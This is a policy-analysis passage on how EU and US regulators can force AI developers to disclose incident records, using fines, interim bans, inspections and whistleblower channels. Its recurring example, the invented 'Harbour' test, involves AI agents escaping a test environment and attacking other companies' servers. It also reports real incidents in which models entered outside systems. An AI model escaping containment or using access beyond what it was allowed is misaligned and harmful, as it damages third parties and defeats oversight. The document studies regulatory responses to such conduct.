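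A site that blocks British visitors may still leave Ofcom's questions unanswered, as Web Prime did. Another pornography site, Fapello, left the British market in January 2026 without telling Ofcom its revenue or which services it ran (Biometric Update, *Ofcom fines geoblocked porn site, signaling tougher age assurance enforcement*, 2026). Ofcom could still fine Fapello but could no longer threaten to cut off its British customers.

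Ofcom may do better to ask the firm's suppliers. It can also demand information from supporting services, access providers and anyone else it believes has it, according to Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026). A payment company knows roughly how much money it has passed on to a website. A cloud company might know when an AI developer ran a large test and how many computers it used, though probably not what the model did.

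### What the AI Act allows

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A restriction might bar new customers or turn off one feature. A withdrawal stops further supply. A recall also affects customers who already have the model, for example by disabling it. The Commission can use these powers without first opening proceedings that could lead to a fine.

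Article 93 requires a measure to be "necessary and appropriate". A provider that withholds its test results is already breaking the Act, so the harder question is whether keeping its model off the market would be proportionate.

The lack of a daily penalty for models helps the Commission's case. Barring a provider from taking new EU customers until it sent the records would be a coercive sanction, and perhaps the only one the Commission has over model providers. A court might object that legislators wrote Article 93 to deal with dangerous models, and that the Commission was using it to replace a penalty they had left out. The Commission would have a stronger argument if it needed the records to decide whether the model was safe to sell.

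The European Commission can act faster by taking interim measures under Article 5(3) of its implementing regulation. These can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission must make a prima facie finding, based on how the evidence looks at first sight, that the provider has broken the Act. The matter must also be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

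An unanswered request is good prima facie evidence of a breach, since the deadline has passed and the Commission has received nothing. But it doesn't show that anyone is in danger. The provider may be hiding a serious risk or protecting a trade secret. The Commission would therefore need other evidence of urgency, as these versions of the Harbour case show.

| What the Commission knows | Prima facie breach? | Urgent risk of serious damage? |
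|---|---|---|
| The developer hasn't answered questions about copyright | Yes | Almost certainly not |
| It hasn't sent the Harbour logs, and the models in the test are not on sale | Yes, if the Act covers the test | Doubtful, unless the developer is still running them unsafely |
| It hasn't sent the logs, and it sells one of the models in the test | Yes | Arguable, because customers may be using a model that can escape |
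| Outside researchers have also made the model on sale attack another company's servers | Yes | Probably |

In the last two cases, the refusal strengthens the Commission's argument because the developer could answer the concern by sending the logs. A refusal alone probably isn't enough to justify restricting access to the market.

The Commission has a similar power under EU competition law, but with a stricter test that requires a risk of "serious and irreparable damage" to competition. It has hardly ever used that power. Its 2019 order that the chipmaker Broadcom suspend some of its contract terms was the first in 18 years. The AI rule doesn't require the damage to be irreparable, but the Commission may be just as cautious with it.

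Interim measures also have an uncertain legal basis. They appear in the Commission's implementing regulation rather than in the Act's own rules on models, so a provider could argue that a regulation on procedure can't create such a power. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, and that an interim measure only does so sooner. It is also unclear whether the Commission could fine a provider for ignoring an interim measure, because Article 101 mentions only measures under Article 93.

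Enforcing a ban against a foreign provider could be difficult. The Act requires most providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there, who must give the AI Office documentation on request. This is similar to the American rule that someone must be able to accept subpoenas on a foreign bank's behalf. But Article 93 and Article 5(3) apply to the provider, and neither mentions orders to app stores or cloud companies. A provider with no EU assets might ignore the ban and keep selling online.

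### What a ban costs

Most of the people who would lose access to a model have done nothing wrong. A company that has built its customer service on the example developer's model can't switch to another overnight, because it would have to rewrite its instructions and test the new model. If hospitals also used the model, the Commission would come under great pressure to lift a ban within days, and the developer would know this. A ban covering only new customers would do less harm, so the Commission could keep it in place longer. It could also restrict only the feature the missing records concern, such as the ability to run long tasks without supervision.

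A ban is much less effective if the developer has already published the model's weights. DeepSeek had released the weights of its best-known model, R1, ten days before the Italian order, so anyone could download and run it. This mattered little for the Garante's purpose, because DeepSeek receives no personal data when someone else runs its model. But it would be a serious problem for a regulator worried about hacking, because the copies would be just as capable as the original. That regulator could ask cloud companies to stop offering the model, but it couldn't recall copies on private computers.

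Other governments may retaliate. After the ruling on the three banks, China passed a law that stops firms from sending securities records abroad without permission, and then issued rules that let it forbid firms to obey certain foreign laws, according to Faruqui and colleagues. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies over the EU's treatment of American technology firms. The possible targets included Mistral, a French AI developer. The Commission should expect a similar reaction if it banned a major American model, even if it demanded only a set of logs. It could make its position easier to defend by publishing the exact condition for lifting the ban.

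Finally, a market ban has no direct effect on a model that the developer uses only internally. The models in the Harbour test might be writing the developer's software or helping to design its next model, and they could continue to do so after the developer had left the EU. The Commission could try restricting the developer's public chatbot until it got the internal logs, but it would need a real connection between the chatbot and the internal models, such as shared weights or safeguards. Otherwise, a court would probably find it disproportionate to punish the chatbot's users over a different model. Bans could also lead developers to keep their most capable models internal for longer, and regulators have the least power to demand information about internal models.

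## Choosing and timing the next step

A regulator facing a stalling firm can often choose among several of these steps, and the harshest is not always the most useful. The choice depends on whether the firm can answer, how much harm the delay causes, whether anyone else has the information, whether the regulator can carry out the step, and whether the step would survive an appeal.

### What decides the next step

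A penalty can't make a firm disclose information it doesn't have. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. If a regulator had asked about such incidents before the review, Anthropic might truthfully have said that it knew of none. An order to search the test runs by a set date would have been more useful than a fine.

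A regulator can test whether a firm is unable or unwilling to comply by asking for items that a willing firm could send within days, such as a list of where it stores the logs, the dates when it will delete them, and a one-hour sample. If the firm sends these and says the rest will take six weeks, the regulator should probably agree a schedule with it. If the firm sends nothing, more time is unlikely to help.

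The harm from delay determines how severe a step the regulator can justify. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 2% chance each week that the example developer's agents will escape again and do €100 million of damage. A week's delay then causes €2 million of damage on average. Barring the developer from the EU would cost it about €96 million a week in revenue, so a ban would be out of proportion even if it removed the whole risk. If the possible damage were €5 billion, a week's delay would cause €100 million of damage on average, and a ban would be easier to defend. Keeping the logs costs the developer almost nothing in either case, so a regulator with the power to order the developer to keep them should do so on the first day.

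A step that loses on appeal can leave the regulator worse off than before, because other firms learn that they can refuse too. The European Commission's weakest point is the AI Act's exemption for research. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) explains that the Act's definitions exclude models used only for research and development before release, and define a provider as someone who places a model on the market. Together, these definitions could let a developer argue that a model still in testing has no provider, so the Commission has nobody to question about it.

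A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules don't apply during testing, but said they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. This reading fits the Act's purpose, but the text supports it less clearly, because a developer whose agents escape isn't supplying a model to anyone. A fine would be easier to defend if the Commission imposed it for withholding records about a model on sale, or about how the developer manages the risks of developing such models. The Commission could then argue about the escaped model without risking the whole fine.

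Finally, a regulator should not threaten a step it lacks the staff to carry out. Before the Commission's powers took effect, only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, as Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe. The EU was adding 38 people that summer, according to Fortune (2026). A team of this size can read thirty letters, but it would struggle to evaluate several models at once. If it demanded a million log entries it couldn't analyse, the developer could comply in full and still gain months of delay.

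### Searching the firm's offices

An inspection takes away the firm's control over what it sends and when. Inspectors can copy a message the firm would have left out of its reply. They can also ask an employee to explain it before the firm's lawyers have agreed on an answer.

The firm may still interfere with the evidence. In May 2006 the European Commission's competition inspectors searched the Munich offices of E.ON Energie, a German energy company. They locked the documents in a room overnight and put a seal on the door. In the morning the seal showed the word "VOID", which appears when someone peels it off. E.ON suggested innocent causes, including a cleaning product and the age of the seal. The Commission couldn't show that anyone had taken a document, but it fined the company €38 million in January 2008 for breaking the seal.

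E.ON lost its last appeal in November 2012, more than six years after the search. The case means the Commission doesn't have to prove what a firm removed, which would often be impossible. But a seal on a door protects paper much better than logs, which someone could delete from another country without breaking the seal.

French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices on 3 February 2026, after X had publicly refused in July 2025 to give them access to the algorithm that chooses which posts its users see and to data about users' posts. They were investigating whether X had manipulated the algorithm. By the time of the search, the investigation also covered material produced by Grok, the chatbot on X. X develops its software mainly in the United States, so the search was more likely to find correspondence and staff accounts than the algorithm itself.

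This search was part of a criminal investigation, and a regulator usually can't get one like it if it suspects only a late answer. The AI Office's inspection powers cover AI systems and premises in the EU. If the incident happened in an internal test at an American developer, inspectors might find messages to European staff about the escape, but probably not the logs.

### Asking other companies

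Cloud companies, outside evaluators and the victims of an attack may each hold part of the record. The Commission can't use Article 91 to question them about a model, because the article covers only the provider and its representative. The FTC, by contrast, can send a civil investigative demand to anyone who may have relevant records.

A cloud company can show when a developer rented computers, how many it used and what it paid. These records are mainly useful for checking the developer's answer. If the developer sends logs from 900 computers but the cloud company billed it for 1,200 on the same night, the regulator can ask about the other 300.

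The contents of the machines are harder to get. American law generally requires a warrant before a cloud company may give the government a customer's stored files, and the FTC can't obtain warrants. The customer may also have encrypted the files. The cloud company also has a commercial reason to resist, because its customers expect it to keep their data private.

Outside evaluators may know more about the test itself. According to KultureGeek, Anthropic's three incidents followed a configuration mistake at Irregular, a company that ran tests for Anthropic. Irregular might therefore have had its own records of how it set up the test environment and when that environment was connected to the internet. Those records wouldn't show what Anthropic's staff knew or did.

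A binding demand would let an evaluator answer without breaking a promise of confidentiality. But evaluators depend on developers for access to models. If regulators regularly got evidence from evaluators, some developers would hire fewer of them or tell them less. This problem matters less where the law requires outside evaluation, because the developer can't stop inviting evaluators.

The company that the agents attacked is often the easiest source, since it wants the regulator to find out what happened. Its logs can show what the agents did on its own computers but not which model was responsible or whether the developer had ignored a warning, as Hugging Face found in July.

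### Disclosures by employees

An employee is better placed than the other sources to tell a regulator what to ask for. Billing records, for example, don't show that a worried engineer wrote a memo in May. Once the regulator knows the memo's date and title, it can demand the memo itself, and the developer can no longer claim that the request is vague.

The AI Office has run a channel for such reports since November 2025. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that engineers, contractors and compliance staff can write to it anonymously in any EU language. They receive a secure inbox where the AI Office can ask follow-up questions. This is a considerable advantage over an anonymous letter, because the first report will rarely contain everything the regulator needs. Companies that build products on another firm's model can complain about that firm through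 a separate channel, but they see how the model behaves in their products, not what happened in an internal test.

Anonymity is weak protection when few people know the secret. If only four engineers can read the Harbour logs, a report that describes those logs narrows the suspects to four. EU law forbids employers from punishing people for reporting breaches, but an engineer in San Francisco may have trouble using it against an American employer. California's SB 53 protects some employees there who work on serious safety risks. American law also lets people disclose a trade secret to the government in confidence to report a suspected breach of the law.

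An employee's report is seldom enough to prove a breach. The employee may have seen only part of the incident, may have misunderstood it, or may have a grievance against a manager. According to Fortune, the Commission has reserved the right to interview staff during its investigations, which could help it test such a report. But Article 91 doesn't mention interviews, so employees could probably decline to be interviewed about a model.

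### The Harbour logs under the AI Act

Suppose the example developer's agents escape from the Harbour test on 10 June 2027. The developer reports the escape but doesn't want anyone to see the logs. As before, assume secrecy is worth €1 million a day to it. The developer also sells advanced models in the EU, and the Commission uses the rules on models.

| Date | What happens | Gain from secrecy since the first deadline |
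|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2027 | The Commission demands the logs by 22 July. | – |
| 21 July | The developer says its engineers are busy and gets three more weeks. | – |
| 12 August | It sends a third of the logs and argues that the Act doesn't cover the rest. | €21 million |
| 15 October | The Commission sends its preliminary findings. | €85 million |
| 8 November | The developer's time to respond ends. | €109 million |
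| 14 January 2028 | The Commission fines it €200 million. | €176 million |

The dates of the European Commission's actions are assumptions, since the law sets only a few of the intervals. The Commission's implementing regulation gives a developer at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings, starting on the next working day. If the Commission had refused the extension and sent its findings on 23 July, it could in theory have fined the developer by 17 August, less than seven weeks after the demand.

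In practice, the Commission first has to write findings that a court will uphold, which causes most of the delay in this example. It also has to show its file to the developer's outside lawyers, who have one week to ask for permission to share further documents with the developer itself. Anyone who supplied those documents may object. The developer's written response can't exceed 50 pages, but annexes don't count toward the limit, so the Commission could still receive thousands of pages of evidence.

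The process stalls again after the fine, because the Commission still doesn't have the logs and the €200 million doesn't increase if the developer keeps withholding them. The developer can appeal, and the Commission often accepts a bank guarantee instead of payment during the appeal. If the case takes as long as the one over E.ON's seal took in the two EU courts, the fine will become final in late 2032.

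The developer can't escape a fine simply by waiting, because the Commission has five years from the end of the refusal to impose one. Each new request or procedural step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. But the evidence could be lost much sooner. If the developer deletes its logs after 90 days, the Harbour logs will disappear on 8 September, and the rules on models don't let the Commission order the developer to keep them.

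### The same logs in an American court

Now suppose the FTC is investigating whether the developer misled customers about safety. It also demands the logs on 1 July. The figures are in dollars.

| Date | What happens | Gain from secrecy since the first deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2027 | The FTC demands the logs by 22 July. | – |
| 20 July | The developer asks the FTC itself to cancel the demand. | – |
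| 27 August | The FTC refuses and sets a new deadline of 10 September. | $36 million |
| 24 September | The FTC asks a court to enforce the demand. | $64 million |
| 24 January 2028 | The judge orders the developer to send the logs by 7 February. | $186 million |
| 22 February | The judge finds it in contempt. A fine of $50,000 starts the next day and doubles daily. | $215 million |
| 28 February | The developer sends the logs. | $221 million |

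The FTC's rules give it 40 days to decide on a developer's request to cancel a demand, and the developer doesn't have to produce the disputed records in the meantime. When the SEC applied to a court to make Elon Musk testify, the order took four months.

Faced with a doubling fine, the developer hands over the logs within a week. But the FTC has needed almost eight months to reach that point, and the delay has cost the developer only its legal fees. A civil contempt fine can't cover the time before the judge's order.

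An appeal could make the delay much longer. In the three Chinese banks' case, 16 weeks passed between the contempt order and the appeal court's decision, and no fines accrued during that time. A similar suspension would postpone the logs until June 2028, about a year after the escape.

Under the AI Act, refusing becomes expensive for the developer, but the Commission may never get the logs. The American court probably does get them, but delay costs the developer almost nothing until the judge has ruled. In either case, the regulator should spend the summer collecting evidence from other sources. The company whose servers the agents reached could supply its own logs in July. If these show that the attack continued after the developer claimed to have stopped it, the regulator has a much stronger case for urgent action.

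### How long real disputes took

The delays in the invented timeline are not unusually long. The table below shows how long firms and individuals took to answer in some of the disputes described earlier. The last column compares each delay with the median time a leading AI model held the top place in Epoch AI's capabilities index. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put this at about seven weeks in 2026.

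| Dispute | Time until an answer or the nearest event | Seven-week periods |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, EU questions about incidents | 18 days | 0.4 |
| Twitter, warrant for Donald Trump's account data | 3 weeks | 0.4 |
| X Corp, Australian questions about child safety | About 10 weeks | 1.5 |
| Elon Musk, testimony to the SEC | 13 months after the first missed date | 8 |
| Marc Rich's company, tax records | 16 months until it agreed to produce them | 10 |
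| LaRouche fundraising committee, donor records | 18 months from the first fine until agents seized them | 11 |
| Three Chinese banks, account records | 19 months until the appeal court ruled | 12 |

These cases suggest that a dispute that reaches the courts can easily last more than a year, unless it begins with a court order, as Twitter's did. They don't show how long a typical demand takes, because most firms answer without a court case and those demands usually go unreported.

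The EU's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic show that the regulator can also cause the delay. Both companies told the Commission about their incidents before announcing them, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). OpenAI announced its incident on 21 July. Virkkunen said the Commission sent specific questions on 6 November, 15 weeks later. The companies answered 18 days after that, if KultureGeek's date for the replies is right.

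Voluntary cooperation took up part of the 15 weeks. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a report that both companies had handed over documents that the AI Office found insufficient. Starting this way was reasonable, but the Commission could have asked its questions in August while it read the documents.

The evidence may take longer than seven weeks to go out of date, because a model that loses first place usually stays on sale, and its successor may share its safeguards and some of its weaknesses. A year later, logs that show staff ignoring an alert are just as useful for deciding whether the company broke the law, but much less useful for deciding whether a model is safe to release. By the time the FTC received the Harbour logs in February, the developer might be testing a model several generations newer.

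### Whether gradual enforcement works

Escalating gradually helps preserve cooperation, and courts are more willing to uphold a harsh step if milder ones have failed. But a firm can use each step to keep the information secret for another few months.

Some of the best evidence comes from American air pollution rules. The Environmental Protection Agency imposes heavier fines and closer supervision on plants that keep breaking them. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) used a model of how plants respond to estimate that the damage from pollution would rise by 164% if the agency treated first-time and repeat offenders alike. The result is not experimental, but it supports the idea that firms respond to the prospect of a harsher next step.

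In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American factories that had promised to check their own compliance with air pollution law. Factories were more likely to keep the promise if regulators inspected them heavily, and if they had made it without being explicitly threatened with sanctions. So a regulator that avoids threats may get better cooperation, as long as it checks what firms do.

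Nielsen and Parker (2009) tested the theory more directly in *Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement*, using businesses' experiences of Australia's competition authority. They found few cases in which officials had followed the tit-for-tat strategy, so the study could give the theory only limited support. It also suggests that officials find the strategy hard to follow even when they believe in it.

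None of these studies is about information demands. An air pollution inspector can often measure what comes out of a chimney, whereas a regulator asking for logs may not notice that some are missing.

Experience with AI developers supports both sides. By May 2026 the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without getting access to it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. But good relations can achieve a lot. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos, although it had no power to demand access, and OpenAI offered the Commission access to one of its models without waiting for a demand.

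But a developer that cooperates voluntarily also decides when to do so. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to give the EU access only in June, after months of requests. By then the Commission's binding powers were due to take effect in less than two months, and its spokesman had said publicly that it would use them to get access if necessary, according to IAPP. Anthropic may have agreed for other reasons, so this is only weak evidence that the approaching deadline helped.

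Christoph compares the AI Office with the Commission's enforcement of its law on large online platforms, where it opened proceedings within months but fined nobody in the first year. He thinks the early proceedings still made platforms take the law more seriously. The first fine, against X, came only two years after the Commission opened that case in December 2023. X was fined partly for keeping researchers from getting public data.

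On balance, the evidence favours starting gently but not waiting long to escalate. Most of the cooperation a regulator wants to protect comes in the first few weeks. A firm that has missed two deadlines and can't explain why is unlikely to become more helpful if given a third.

### Making delay less rewarding

The simplest remedy is to set the dates for escalation in advance. The Commission could state in its first demand that it will send preliminary findings one week after a missed deadline, unless the developer proves it needs more time. In the Harbour case, it would then send its findings on 29 July, and the developer would have until 19 August to respond. If the Commission decided two weeks later, it would impose the fine on 2 September, 19 weeks earlier than in the example.

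Deadlines that trigger the next step automatically help a cautious regulator most, because officials no longer have to decide each time whether to provoke a powerful company. These deadlines can also penalize firms that are late for honest reasons, so firms need a quick way to get an extension. In the EU, only the start of the process can be automatic, because the Commission must consider the firm's response before imposing a fine.

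A bill that Senators Schatz and Warner introduced on 24 September 2026 would create an AI Safety Board and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. The maximum for a single violation is a quarter of what the example developer gains from secrecy each day. The penalty would exceed the gain only if the board counted at least five violations, for instance by treating each missing set of logs separately. After *Jarkesy*, the board might also have to prove its case to a jury before collecting any penalty.

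Faster courts would help American regulators more than larger fines. There is already a precedent for a deadline: when a judge jails a witness for refusing to testify, the appeal court must decide the appeal within 30 days. If Congress gave judges 30 days to rule on an agency's demand for AI incident records, the FTC would get the Harbour logs about 13 weeks sooner. Rushed judges would be more likely to misunderstand technical objections, and other cases would have to wait, so it would be sensible to limit the fast procedure to serious incidents and to records that the agency has described precisely.

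Standing duties to disclose avoid much of the dispute, because the developer has to send or preserve the information before anyone asks. California, New York and the EU already require reports of serious incidents. A stronger law could require developers to keep the full logs of any test in which agents reached the internet without permission, and to deposit an encrypted copy with an independent body within a few days. The regulator and the developer might still argue for months about who could read the copy, but the logs would be preserved in the meantime.

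These duties can cover only the records that legislators thought of. A law written in 2024 might not mention the message boards that agents build for themselves. Developers also write the incident reports, and a regulator that receives hundreds of them may overlook the one that matters. Standing duties therefore work best for a short list of records whose loss would be serious, with information demands for everything else.

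In an emergency, a regulator may need to start with a severe step. If the developer is still running the models that escaped, the regulator doesn't have time to try persuasion, a deadline and a fine first. The best severe step is a narrow one, such as an order to disconnect those models from the internet. This would hardly affect customers, and the developer could end it by sending the logs.

A regulator may call too many things emergencies, particularly if the severe step is quicker than the ordinary procedure. A time limit would reduce this risk. The order could expire after 14 days unless the regulator showed a court or an independent panel that the danger continued, and the developer would get its hearing within that time. The Commission's power to order interim measures has no built-in time limit, so the Commission would have to set one in each decision.
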